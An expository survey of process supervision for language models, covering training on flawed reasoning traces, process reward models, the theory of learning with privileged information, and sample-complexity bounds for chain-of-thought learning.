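# What process supervision transmits when the supervised steps are flawed

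## Process supervision and the ways a supervised step can be flawed

Process supervision trains language models by showing or grading the intermediate steps of a solution as well as its final answer. Outcome supervision shows or grades only the final answer. The difference matters most in mathematics, programming and planning, where a model writes out several steps, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it commits to an answer. Training on reasoning traces usually helps models reach right answers. Models often improve even when the steps are wrong or unrelated to the problem, so the correctness of the steps cannot fully explain the improvement.

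### Steps to imitate

Steps can enter training as demonstrations. In supervised fine-tuning, a developer takes a model already trained on general text and trains it further on problems paired with target solutions. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, counted fine-tuning as process-based when the target includes the worked steps and as outcome-based when it contains only the answer. The person or model that supplies the steps is the teacher, and the model that learns from them is the student. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which a very large teacher, such as DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion parameters, writes reasoning traces to train students with roughly 3 to 32 billion parameters.

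The student learns one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Let $x$ be the problem and $y_1, \dots, y_N$ the tokens of the target, trace first and answer last. Fine-tuning adjusts the student's parameters $\theta$ to make this loss small:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the probability the student assigns to the next target token, given the problem and the earlier target tokens. A probability of 0.9 on the target token adds about 0.11 to the loss, and a probability of 0.1 adds about 2.3. No term in the formula measures whether the target is true. If the teacher wrote that 3 × 4 = 11, the student lowers its loss by predicting 11, just as it would by predicting 12 if the teacher had written 12.

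It helps to split the target into a trace $r$ and an answer $a$. The loss on one example is then

$$-\log p_\theta(r \mid x) \;-\; \log p_\theta(a \mid x, r)$$

while outcome supervision on the same problem uses only $-\log p_\theta(a \mid x)$. So demonstrations change training in two places. They add a term for producing the trace, and they alter the answer term, because the student now learns to predict the answer with the teacher's steps in front of it. A bad trace can do its work through either term. It can teach the student to write bad steps, and it can teach the student to give a right answer after steps that do not lead there.

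### Steps to grade

Steps can also enter training as work to be marked. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to find the first major mistake in a solution written by a model. Every step before the mistake then counted as correct, and that step and all later ones as incorrect. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had people label each step positive, negative or neutral, and likewise used the labels only up to the first incorrect step. (They reserve the term "process supervision" for this kind of training; Uesato and colleagues also apply it to demonstrations.)

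Human labels are expensive. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) describes an automatic substitute in which a model finishes the solution many times from a given step, and the step's grade is the share of attempts that reach the known answer. This grade measures the step's usefulness, which is close to correctness but not the same, so a false step will score well if the model usually recovers from it.

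A process reward model is trained to predict such grades, and developers use it in two main ways. One is selection, in which a generator writes many solutions to a problem and the reward model picks the best. Lightman and colleagues scored a solution by multiplying the estimated probabilities that each step is correct, so a two-step solution with estimates of 0.95 and 0.9 scores 0.855. Xiao and Zhu also give simpler rules, such as taking the lowest step score.

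The other use is reinforcement learning, in which a model writes traces and an algorithm makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. Xiao and Zhu show how to turn a running score into a reward for each step by subtracting the previous step's score. If the score rises from 0.4 to 0.9 at one step and falls to 0.1 at the next, the rewards are +0.5 and −0.8.

Wrong grades used for selection spoil the choice among solutions but don't change the model that writes the steps, whereas wrong grades used in reinforcement learning do change that model.

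### Right answers and valid traces

All the experiments on flawed steps use two measurements. Answer accuracy is the share of problems whose final answer is right, regardless of the steps before it. Trace validity is the share of traces in which every step follows from the problem and the earlier steps. *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2024) similarly counts a chain as correct only if each of its steps is correct. One bad step in fifty makes a trace invalid, so a model with zero trace validity may still write many valid steps.

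The two measurements can differ because a model may reach the right answer by luck, or by a route that never appears in its steps. Xiao and Zhu give the example of solving 2x + 4 = 10 by claiming that x must be half of 10, which is 5, and then subtracting 2 to get x = 3. The answer is correct even though the reasoning is invalid. Such cases are not rare on hard problems. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, cite a benchmark on which invalid traces with correct answers reached 51.8% for olympiad-level mathematics.

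Ordinary prose is hard to check for validity, so several groups use artificial tasks that a program can check. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models only on valid traces for computer-generated school mathematics problems, where the generator records which quantities each step should use. On problems with 15 operations, at the upper end of the training range, 0.5% of correct answers came with an invalid trace. At 23 operations, well beyond that range, 31.6% did. Slightly more than half of those invalid traces were grammatical and had correct arithmetic, and the checker could detect the fault only by comparing them with the problem.

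This matters for building training data because the usual method is to sample several traces from a teacher and keep the ones that end in the right answer. This filter keeps a trace like the one for 2x + 4 = 10 but discards a long, mostly sound trace with one late error.

### One problem, five flaws

A small problem can illustrate every kind of flaw. Three boxes hold 4 pens each, and the owner gives away 5 pens. How many are left?

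| Kind of example | What the student receives | State of the steps | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct trace | 3 × 4 = 12, 12 − 5 = 7. Answer: 7 | Valid | Right |
| Error not carried forward | 3 × 4 = 11, 12 − 5 = 7. Answer: 7 | First step false, second uses the true value | Right |
| Error carried forward | 3 × 4 = 11, 11 − 5 = 6. Answer: 6 | First step false, second builds on it | Wrong |
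| Swapped trace | 6 × 10 = 60, 60 − 8 = 52. Answer: 7 | True arithmetic from another problem | Right |
| Scrambled trace | = 12 5 × 7 3 − = 12 4. Answer: 7 | The correct tokens in random order | Right |
| Wrong grade | 3 × 4 = 12, marked as an error | Valid, but the grade is false | Right |

The distinction between an error that stays in one step and one that spreads comes from Havrilla and Iyer (2024), in *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data*. They created static noise by altering a finished trace. Dynamic noise enters while the program is still computing the trace, so every later step inherits it. They found that fine-tuning tolerates far more static noise than dynamic noise, and their explanation applies to the pens example. A student that sees "3 × 4 = 11, 12 − 5 = 7" can still predict the 12 from the problem itself, and the 7 from the 12. If the trace continues with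 "11 − 5" instead, the student can no longer reach 7 by correct reasoning from that step.

Havrilla and Iyer expected solutions written by large models to contain a lot of static noise and less dynamic noise. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) suggests the opposite, because early errors in a diagnostic training run typically persisted to the end of the trace. But its error analysis covered 601 traces that had all ended in a wrong answer. Traces that recovered from an early mistake would often have ended correctly and so would not have been in the sample. Both views may be right about different traces.

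An error carried forward usually produces a trace that ends in a wrong answer, called a wrong-answer trace. Such traces are better than their name suggests. In the pens example, the trace still shows the student that it should multiply boxes by pens and then subtract, and the subtraction, 11 − 5 = 6, is correct. *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes traces from real models as often only partly flawed.

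Swapping in the steps from another problem is more drastic. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) paired each maze in a training set with the search steps for a different maze, followed by the correct path for the original. Such traces keep the right form and some general information about the domain but have no connection to the problem. The swapped row in the table could come from a question about 6 railway carriages with 10 seats each and 8 passengers. Its steps are true and in good order, but they don't help count the pens.

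Scrambling does roughly the reverse, keeping the 12 and the 7 but destroying every step. Experimenters can also scramble only part of a trace. Puduppully and colleagues shuffled the tokens of the opening sentences and left the rest readable, which is a much milder treatment than the one in the table. Reordering whole steps, as in "12 − 5 = 7, 3 × 4 = 12", differs from scrambling tokens because each step is still legible and only the order is wrong.

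A wrong grade does not change the text of the step. If a process reward model learns that 3 × 4 = 12 is an error, it will rank the correct solution lower, and using the model in reinforcement learning will make that solution rarer. Approving 3 × 4 = 11 is the opposite grading mistake.

### Why correctness came into doubt

Lightman and colleagues recommended process supervision partly because they thought it trained models better, since grading each step shows where an error is, while grading the answer shows only that there is one. They also saw an advantage for AI safety, because process supervision directly rewards a model for following a "human-endorsed chain-of-thought". Both arguments make most sense if the model learns from the content of the steps.

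Later experiments cast doubt on that assumption. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models only on wrong-answer traces and kept 94.7% of the accuracy gain in mathematics that correct-answer traces had produced. In the maze experiments, a model trained on swapped traces solved 83.3% of test mazes of the familiar type, compared with 79.9% for training on correct traces and 10.0% for training on answers alone.

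These comparisons use different baselines. Yu and colleagues measured the gain over the untrained starting model, so their figure includes whatever gain any fine-tuning on long solutions would bring. Valmeekam and colleagues had a model trained on answers alone, which isolates the contribution of the trace. Comparing against such a model can reverse the conclusion. When Puduppully and colleagues tried swapped traces on school mathematics, the model got 81.7% of familiar problems right, while a model trained with no trace got 87.6%.

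### Five candidate explanations

If flawed steps can help, something other than their truth must be doing at least part of the work. The literature suggests five candidates.

1. Correct content: the student learns true facts and sound inferences from the steps.
2. Extra information: the steps tell the student something about the task that the final answer leaves out, such as which quantities to combine, even if some of the steps are false.
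3. Form of reasoning: the student picks up the habit of breaking a problem into parts and working through them in order, whatever the parts contain.
4. Added computation: each token the student writes before its answer gives it another pass through its network, and so more processing per problem.
5. Regularization: having to predict a trace makes it harder for the student to overfit the training answers, and so improves its results on new problems without telling it anything about the task.

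Each candidate implies a different pattern of losses as the steps get worse. In the table, "gain" means improvement over training on answers alone or, for grades, over not training on grades.

| Explanation | Error carried forward | Swapped trace | Scrambled trace | Wrong grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct content | Gain shrinks as false steps multiply | Gain mostly goes | Gain goes | Gain shrinks as wrong grades multiply |
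| Extra information | Gain lasts while the steps still reveal the method | Only general information about the domain remains | Some gain remains, since the right numbers are present | Gain lasts while grades track correctness on average |
| Form of reasoning | Gain lasts | Gain lasts | Gain goes | Gain lasts if grading still favors orderly traces |
| Added computation | Gain lasts | Gain lasts | Gain lasts at equal length | Gain lasts if grading still favors long traces |
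| Regularization | Gain lasts | Gain lasts | Gain lasts | Some gain possible even from random grades |

The first column does little to settle the question. Suppose nine training examples in ten give 3 × 4 as 12 and the tenth gives 11. The loss is smallest when the student assigns 12 a probability of 0.9, so a student that always writes its most probable token will write 12 every time. Good results from wrong-answer traces are therefore compatible with the view that correct content matters, at least when most of the steps are right and the errors are scattered.

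Results from swapped and scrambled traces are harder to explain away because these traces separate form from information about the problem. If the gain survives swapping but not scrambling, that favors form as the explanation. The reverse result would favor extra information. If the gain survives both, the remaining explanations are added computation and regularization, which an experimenter can tell apart by making the trained student answer without writing a trace. A gain from added computation should vanish without the extra passes, whereas a gain from regularization should remain because it is already in the parameters.

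## Intermediate steps as privileged information

Reasoning traces belong to a wider class of training data, which a learner has while it trains and lacks afterwards. Vashist and Vapnik (2009), in *A new learning paradigm*, called such data privileged information. Ordinary supervised learning uses pairs of an input $x$ and a label $y$. Their setting uses triples:

$$(x_1, x_1^*, y_1), \dots, (x_n, x_n^*, y_n)$$

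A teacher supplies the extra element $x^*$. The learner must still produce a rule that predicts $y$ from $x$ alone, as in ordinary learning.

*Learning Using Privileged Information* (Vapnik and Izmailov, 2015) gives the example of a program that sorts biopsy images into cancer and non-cancer. Each training image comes with a pathologist's report, but there is no time to consult a pathologist during surgery. Another example is predicting a patient's condition three weeks after an operation. The records of past patients include complications that nobody could have known about beforehand. In both cases the privileged information $x^*$ is missing at prediction time, so it can help only by changing which rule the learner picks.

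### Slack and the speed of learning

The first method for using $x^*$ extends the support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary and tries to keep every training example at least a set distance from it. Real data rarely allow this, so the machine gives each example a slack $\xi_i$, the amount by which it falls short. An example with slack 0 is safely on the correct side, one with slack 0.5 is on the correct side but too close, and one with slack 2 is on the wrong side. With labels of +1 and −1, the machine solves

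$$\min_{w,\,b,\,\xi}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 + C\sum_{i=1}^{n}\xi_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i(\langle w, x_i\rangle + b) \ge 1-\xi_i,\ \ \xi_i \ge 0$$

where $w$ and $b$ fix the boundary and $C$ sets the price of slack.

The final classifier uses only $w$ and $b$, but training also has to estimate a slack for each example. For $n$ training examples with $d$ features, Sharmanska, Quadrianto and Lampert (2014), in *Learning to Transfer Privileged Information*, count $n + d + 1$ unknowns. With 10,000 images of 50 features each, that makes 10,051 unknowns, of which 51 would remain if an oracle supplied the slacks.

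Privileged information could make learning much faster. The standard bounds on error shrink in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of training examples, if some available rule fits the data perfectly, but only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ if none does. Vapnik and Izmailov show that a learner who knows the slacks of the best available rule gets the faster rate even on data that no rule fits. They calculate that 320 examples then give a bound of the same order as 100,000 would otherwise.

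No real teacher knows the slacks, so the method, called SVM+, estimates them from the privileged information:

$$\xi_i = \langle w^*, x_i^*\rangle + b^*$$

If the pathologist's report has 20 features, SVM+ replaces the 10,000 slacks with 21 unknowns. A report that mentions abnormal cells of unclear origin indicates a hard image, which SVM+ can leave on the wrong side of the boundary instead of bending the boundary to fit it. Sharmanska and colleagues therefore interpret SVM+ as sorting examples into easy and hard and concentrating on the easy ones. On this reading, $x^*$ only needs to indicate how much weight to give each image, and need not contain any method for classifying images.

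The fast rate requires both the candidate rules and the candidate slack functions to have finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of examples that a set of rules can label in every possible way. The slack function must also be easy to learn. In standard situations its estimate improves only at the rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$, and Vapnik and Izmailov get a faster rate only if the teacher has chosen a specially suitable kind of $x^*$.

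Sharoni and Sabato (2023), in *On the Capacity Limits of Privileged ERM*, studied a related method in which a function of $x^*$ marks training examples to ignore. They disproved an earlier claim about the method's capacity and showed that its worst-case guarantees can beat those for learning without $x^*$ only if the privileged part has a capacity similar to or smaller than that of the ordinary part. They worry about cases such as a classifier for low-resolution images that has high-resolution versions as $x^*$. A reasoning trace is more like the high-resolution image than a pathologist's short report, since it may run to thousands of tokens for a problem of a few lines. The classical guarantees therefore give process supervision little support, though they don't rule out a benefit in practice.

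### Learning from a teacher's soft labels

Another approach passes on the teacher's judgment of each example and leaves out $x^*$ itself. Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues (2015), in *Unifying distillation and privileged information*, call it generalized distillation, after the practice of training one model on another's predictions. It has three steps:

1. Train a teacher to predict $y$ from $x^*$ alone.
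2. Have the teacher give each training example a soft label $s_i$, which is a probability for each class. A setting called the temperature controls how far these probabilities spread out.
3. Train a student $f$, which sees only $x$, on a mixture of true labels and soft labels.

The student's loss is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[(1-\lambda)\,\ell\big(y_i, f(x_i)\big) + \lambda\,\ell\big(s_i, f(x_i)\big)\Big]$$

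Here $f(x_i)$ is the student's set of probabilities, $\ell$ is the same kind of log loss as in fine-tuning, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how closely the student imitates the teacher.

Suppose an image does show cancer, the teacher gives cancer a probability of 0.7, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. The student's loss on that image is smallest when it predicts 0.85, halfway between the teacher's probability and certainty. If a misleading report lowers the teacher's probability to 0.2, the student's best prediction is 0.6, which still favors cancer. With $\lambda$ at 1, it would be 0.2. The true labels reduce the effect of a bad teacher, and Lopez-Paz and colleagues describe $\lambda$ as a way to fall back on regular learning if necessary.

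They argue that a teacher helps most when data are scarce, when the teacher's own task is simple, and when soft labels teach faster than hard ones. They assume the learning rates this argument requires, so a developer can use it to decide what to look for in $x^*$, but not to show that any particular $x^*$ meets these conditions.

Lopez-Paz and colleagues also considered the more obvious plan of predicting $x^*$ from $x$ and then classifying with both. They thought it cumbersome, because writing a pathologist's report from an image is probably harder than deciding whether the image shows cancer. A language model that writes out its reasoning follows nearly the same plan.

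### Potential and realization

Whatever the method, the learner loses $x^*$ in the end, and some of the benefit may go with it. Bokov, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach*, separate two quantities. The potential of $x^*$ is the difference in error between a learner that never has it and one that keeps it for good:

$$G = R_{\text{never}} - R_{\text{always}}$$

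Potential is the reduction in error when the predictor can see $x^*$, and realization is the part of that reduction that remains when it sees only $x$. If the error is 30% without $x^*$ and 10% with it, the potential is 20 points. If a learner trained with $x^*$ has an error of 25% when it sees only $x$, it has realized 5 of those points.

How much survives depends on what Bokov and colleagues call the deployment map, a procedure that turns a rule using both $x$ and $x^*$ into a rule using $x$ alone. A natural choice is to average the rule's predictions over all the values of $x^*$ that are plausible for the given $x$. A foolish choice would be to replace every learned rule with the same fixed one, which would waste the whole potential. They derive a sufficient condition for the deployed predictor to have a better guarantee than one that never had $x^*$:

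$$\Delta Z > c\,D$$

$\Delta Z$ measures how much $x^*$ improves the fit to the training data, minus a penalty for complexity. $D$ is the training error that returns when the map removes $x^*$, and the constant $c$ sets the weight of training error. The condition compares upper bounds on error, so the true errors could still be in the opposite order.

In one experiment, Bokov and colleagues estimated two overlapping clusters from eight points, with each point's cluster as $x^*$. Across different amounts of overlap, $\Delta Z$ correlated at 0.91 with the gain on new data. In another, a model learned a circular boundary from 50 points whose labels were unreliable near the boundary. Here $x^*$ measured each point's distance from the boundary, so it showed which labels to distrust. As the researchers added noise to this measurement, the gain in accuracy shrank to about zero.

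So useless $x^*$ did no lasting harm, but the design probably made this easy. Very noisy measurements are mostly large, and the model took a large distance as a sign of a reliable label, so it gradually returned to treating all labels as equally reliable. Removing $x^*$ also did no harm in either experiment, because the rules with and without it shared the same parameters. The results are good evidence about potential but not much evidence about realization in harder cases.

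### A student that writes its own steps

For a language model, the problem is $x$, the reasoning trace is $x^*$ and the answer is $y$. The match is exact for a student that trains on traces and then answers directly. Most students write a trace $r$ of their own first, and such a student gives the answer $a$ with probability

$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\,p(a \mid x, r)$$

The sum runs over all the traces the student might write. In fine-tuning, the student learns to answer after the teacher's trace, but in use it answers after its own, and any errors in that trace affect the answer.

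Suppose the student is right 95% of the time after a good trace and 10% of the time after a bad one, and writes a good trace for 60% of problems. Its accuracy is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.10, or 61%. Always answering correctly after a good trace would raise this only to 64%, while writing good traces for 80% of problems would raise it to 78%.

The plan that Lopez-Paz and colleagues thought cumbersome is more promising here than for biopsies, because each step may be easy once the earlier ones are in place, even if the answer is hard to reach directly. The student still needs practice with its own imperfect steps, which ordinary fine-tuning on traces doesn't provide. In *Toward Privileged Foundation Models*, Ding and Akoglu (2026) built such practice into the training of models that make predictions from tables of data. They generated the training tables with programs, so they could supply an encoding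 of the program as $x^*$. Their model learned to reconstruct the encoding from the table, and during training they gradually replaced the true encoding with the model's estimate. In a simplified trial, a model with reconstructed $x^*$ performed about as well as one that still had the true $x^*$.

The mapping is inexact in other ways too. Bokov and colleagues assume that $x^*$ doesn't depend on the learner and that the deployment map doesn't depend on the training data. A trace that the student writes breaks both assumptions. Traces also tend to reveal the answer. A reader who sees "12 − 5 = 7" can copy the 7, so the potential looks very large even if the reader has learned nothing about counting pens. A trace also gives the student extra passes through its network, which have no counterpart in a theory where $x^*$ is absent at test time.

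### Steps as inputs

Fine-tuning uses steps as extra targets that the student must learn to write, but a developer can instead put them in the prompt. Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) did this in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* because several companies hide their best models' reasoning and reveal only the actions, such as which software tools a model called.

They collected successful runs of DeepSeek-chat-v3.1, a large open model, on customer service for an online shop and on travel planning. For each training task, they took the successful run with the fewest steps and made three versions of $x^*$ from it: the full tool calls, the tool names alone, and a hint the smaller model wrote for itself after reading the run. They obtained $x^*$ for 300 of the 500 shop tasks and all 45 travel tasks.

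In their main method, π-Distill, one model is both teacher and student. It is the teacher when $x^*$ is in its prompt and the student when it isn't. The teacher attempts the task, and training maximizes

$$\alpha\,J_{\text{teacher}} + (1-\alpha)\,J_{\text{student}}$$

The first term makes the teacher's successful attempts more likely when $x^*$ is present, and the second makes them more likely when it is absent. Both terms also penalize divergence between teacher and student, so that the teacher favors attempts the student could plausibly have made. A second method, on-policy self-distillation, has the student make the attempts and penalizes it for departing from the teacher's probabilities. The student therefore trains on its own steps, including its mistakes.

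For Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, the share of new tasks completed was as follows.

| Training | Travel planning | Online shop |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 23.6% | 3.4% |
| Reinforcement learning without $x^*$ | 27.5% | 23.9% |
| Fine-tuning on full reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 32.3% | 29.1% |
| On-policy self-distillation | 37.5% | 27.3% |
| π-Distill (range over three values of $\alpha$) | 40.7–44.1% | 29.7–31.1% |

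π-Distill used only the actions and still beat imitation of the full reasoning, by a wide margin in travel planning and a slim one in the shop. With a model half the size, the shop scores were about level.

Penaloza and colleagues measured the initial usefulness of each $x^*$ by comparing the untrained model's scores with and without it. In travel planning, some versions of $x^*$ initially lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's scores. Training only the student ($\alpha = 0$) then generally went badly, but training the teacher as well could turn the same $x^*$ into a gain, because the model learned how to use it. How useful the steps can be therefore depends partly on the model that reads them. In the shop tasks, when only the teacher was trained ($\alpha = 1$) and $x^*$ contained just the tool names, the teacher learned to ignore them, and the results fell below plain reinforcement learning.

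### Steps as hints

Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, used partial solutions to help a model find right answers it would never have found alone. In the usual form of reinforcement learning for reasoning, the model attempts a problem several times, and each attempt $i$ earns a reward $R_i$ of 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one. The update depends on the advantage, the attempt's reward minus the average:

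$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} R_j$$

If one attempt in eight succeeds, it has an advantage of 0.875 and each of the others has −0.125. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

Qu and colleagues chose problems on which Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all of 128 attempts. As a hint, they added the opening of a human-written solution to the prompt. They tried a coarse set of lengths and used the shortest opening that let the model succeed once. If none worked, they used a random piece shorter than a quarter of the solution. Half the training prompts included the hint. The reward depended only on the final answer, and the model was never trained to predict the words of the hint.

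They compared this with two kinds of fine-tuning, one on complete human solutions and one on the same openings followed by the model's own correct continuation. In the table, "one try" is the chance that a single attempt is right, and "16 tries" is the chance that at least one of 16 attempts is right. HMMT is a mathematics competition that was not part of the training.

| Training | Hard problems, one try | Hard problems, 16 tries | HMMT 2025, one try |
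|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.6% | 7.4% | 29.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, no hints | 13.6% | 32.9% | 31.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with hints (POPE) | 15.5% | 42.5% | 37.8% |
| Fine-tuning on full solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% | 24.5% |
| Fine-tuning on openings plus own continuations | 5.1% | 24.5% | 30.1% |

The models trained on the hard problems, so the HMMT column is the better test of general skill. The hints mattered more when the training set also contained easy problems. With 1,000 easy problems included, accuracy on the hard ones was 2.2% without hints and 14.0% with them, because without hints reinforcement learning concentrated on problems the model could already solve.

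The human solutions worked better as hints than as training targets. Fine-tuning on the full solutions left the model worse at HMMT than before. Qu and colleagues attribute this to style, because people write solutions very differently from how the model reasons, and copying them disrupts habits that work. The fine-tuned models may also trail reinforcement learning partly because they had less training. The paper describes both fine-tuning methods as leading into reinforcement learning, but presents that combination as a separate experiment, so the fine-tuned models in the table may not have had the additional training. In the separate experiment, fine-tuning before reinforcement learning gave virtually no improvement over reinforcement learning alone in how many hard problems the model could solve.

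In another test relevant to realization, Qu and colleagues told the model to continue from the hint without repeating or rephrasing any of it. The model then solved more problems with the hint but did worse without it. Their explanation is that a model that restates the hint in its own words works through reasoning it might later reach unaided, whereas a model that continues without restating it learns to complete solutions that it can't start on its own.

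### What to expect from wrong steps

Neither paper set out to supply false steps, but the framework suggests that a learner that can ignore a bad $x^*$ should lose little. In generalized distillation, the true labels limit the damage as long as $\lambda$ is not too high. In POPE, a false hint that makes every hinted attempt fail produces no update, and the half of the prompts without hints continues as ordinary reinforcement learning, so the false hint mainly wastes computation. But if an attempt repeats the false hint and still reaches the right answer, the reward strengthens the whole attempt, including the false step.

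Fine-tuning on traces offers less protection, because the student lowers its loss on a trace only by getting better at reproducing it. A student that has learned to write false steps will write them after training too, and whether its answers are right then depends on whether it has also learned to disregard those steps. It can learn this if the training answers are right and can be predicted from the problem alone, but not if it needs the steps to reach the answer.

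By this reasoning, a student trained on swapped traces can at best write out the trace, ignore it and answer as if it had trained on answers alone. The school mathematics results are consistent with this, since swapped traces left accuracy slightly below that of training without traces. Contrary to this reasoning, swapped traces brought a large gain over training on answers alone in the maze experiments. Information about the individual maze cannot explain that gain, just as it could not explain a gain from empty or random privileged information. The remaining possible explanations are general knowledge of mazes, the form of the reasoning, the added computation and regularization.

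## What correct steps add and how much error they can bear

The classical theory of privileged information guarantees little benefit from extra data as large as a reasoning trace. More recent theory covers traces directly and has much stronger results for correct ones. A wrong rule can reach the right answer to almost every problem through the wrong steps, so a student that sees the steps can reject it much sooner.

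### Ruling out wrong rules

Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, treat learning as a choice from a set $\mathcal{H}$ of candidate rules. Each rule turns a problem into a trace and an answer. One of them, $h_\star$, is the true rule and produced all the training data. The student compares both traces and answers in training but is tested only on answers.

For any rival rule $h$, they measure how easily the data can separate it from the true one:

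$$I(h_\star, h) = -\log \Pr_x\big[h \text{ and } h_\star \text{ give the same trace and the same answer}\big]$$

If the two rules agree on every problem, this is 0 and no amount of data can separate them. If they agree on half of all problems, it is log 2, or about 0.69. The CoT information at error level $\varepsilon$ is the smallest such value among the rivals that matter, which are those whose answers are wrong on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of problems:

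$$I(\varepsilon) = \min_{h:\ \text{error}(h) > \varepsilon} I(h_\star, h)$$

The number of examples needed follows from a short argument. Each such rival agrees with the true rule on a random problem with probability at most $e^{-I(\varepsilon)}$, so it survives $m$ independent examples with probability at most $e^{-mI(\varepsilon)}$. There are at most $|\mathcal{H}|$ rivals, so the chance that any survives is at most $|\mathcal{H}|\,e^{-mI(\varepsilon)}$. Setting this equal to a tolerated failure probability $\delta$ and solving for $m$ gives

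$$m = \frac{\log|\mathcal{H}| + \log(1/\delta)}{I(\varepsilon)}$$

With this many examples, any rule that reproduces all the training traces and answers has an error of at most $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$. This holds if the set of possible rules is finite and includes the true one, the problems are drawn independently, the traces contain no errors, and the student can find a rule that fits all the training data. The result doesn't limit how long that search might take. For infinite sets of rules, Altabaa and colleagues prove a similar bound based on VC dimension.

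The standard bound for training on answers alone has $\varepsilon$ in place of $I(\varepsilon)$. The CoT information is never smaller than $\varepsilon$, because two rules that give different answers to a problem differ on it whether or not their steps match. Correct traces therefore can't make this bound worse, but they may not improve it. If the rule for writing steps can vary independently of the rule for giving answers, the steps carry no information about the answers. If a trace contains the whole rule, $I(\varepsilon)$ is infinite, so one example is enough.

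### Twenty traces or 1,390 answers

Suppose there are $2^{20}$ candidate rules, about a million. Every wrong rule gives a wrong answer on 1% of problems but matches the true steps on only half of them. The logarithm of $2^{20}$ is 13.86. Ignoring the confidence term $\log(1/\delta)$, the student needs

$$\frac{13.86}{0.01} \approx 1{,}390 \text{ answers} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{13.86}{0.69} \approx 20 \text{ traces.}$$

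Each trace eliminates about half of the remaining wrong rules, so 20 traces cut a million down to about one. That one remains because the figure of 20 leaves out the confidence term. To be 99% sure that no wrong rule remains, the student needs 27 traces or about 1,850 answers.

The seventyfold saving comes entirely from the assumption that rules that give nearly the same answers often differ in their steps. Altabaa and colleagues expect this to be typical of multi-step computation. They tested the theory in simulations of finite automata, simple machines that read a string and move between states, using the list of visited states as the trace. The number of examples needed closely matched the predictions. But in ordinary mathematics a problem may have several valid solutions, so a student could reject a good rule because its steps are different.

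### Longer reasoning

Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, asked how the number of examples grows with the length of the reasoning. In their model, a student must learn a rule for writing the next token. Applying the rule $T$ times produces a trace, and the last token is the answer. If the set of next-token rules has finite VC dimension, then with full traces the student needs at most

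$$m \le \frac{c}{\varepsilon}\left(\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

examples, where $c$ depends on the set of rules but not on $T$. With answers alone, the number can grow at almost any rate between constant and proportional to $T$.

One of their constructions shows how answers can become so uninformative. Each rule contains a hidden sequence of bits. If the input is the beginning of that sequence, the rule outputs the next bit. Otherwise, it outputs 0. These next-token rules are about as simple as possible, with a VC dimension of 1. But the VC dimension of the answers after $T$ steps is $T$, so a student trained only on answers needs on the order of 1,000 times as many examples for 1,000 steps as for one.

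For other sets of rules, the number of answers needed doesn't grow with $T$, so traces give no advantage that increases with length. Hanneke and colleagues also built a case, outside the finite-VC setting, in which traces are useless. Each rule has an endless list of arbitrary bits. On prompt number $k$, it writes the $k$-th bit, then 0, then the same bit again, and so on. After an even number of steps, the answer is always 0, so there is nothing to learn. After an odd number, the answer is the $k$-th bit, and full traces for other prompts give no clue to it because the bits are arbitrary.

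Later work removed most of the remaining gaps for correct traces. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) treats the whole trace as a single label, so one wrong action makes all of it wrong. Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026) report in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* that even under this strict criterion, the best possible learner needs no more examples for a long trace than for a single token, up to a constant factor. That learner is computationally impractical. Their simpler method trains several models on random resamples of the data and takes a majority vote on each token. It achieves the same rate when there are only two possible tokens.

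### When some of the traces are wrong

Suppose that 10% of the traces in the million-rule example contain an error. A student that rejects any rule that disagrees with a trace will reject the true rule as soon as it meets a flawed trace. The chance that all 20 traces are error-free is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. More data lowers this chance, to about 6% with 27 traces.

A noise-tolerant student picks the rule with the fewest mismatches instead. If the errors are so scattered that no candidate rule reproduces any flawed trace, the true rule mismatches 10% of the traces and each wrong rule mismatches 55%. A wrong rule can tie with the true one only if it matches every sound trace in the sample. Each trace has a 0.55 chance of being either flawed or matched by a given wrong rule, and solving $2^{20} \times 0.55^m = 1$ gives $m \approx 23$. The student therefore needs only three more examples when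 a tenth of the traces contain errors. By the same calculation, the traces remain more useful than error-free answers until 98% of them are flawed.

Systematic errors are more dangerous than random ones. Suppose the teacher sometimes follows a wrong rule, which produces all the flawed traces and also matches half the sound ones. Once more than a third of the traces are flawed, the wrong rule fits the data better than the true rule, and further examples only strengthen the evidence for it.

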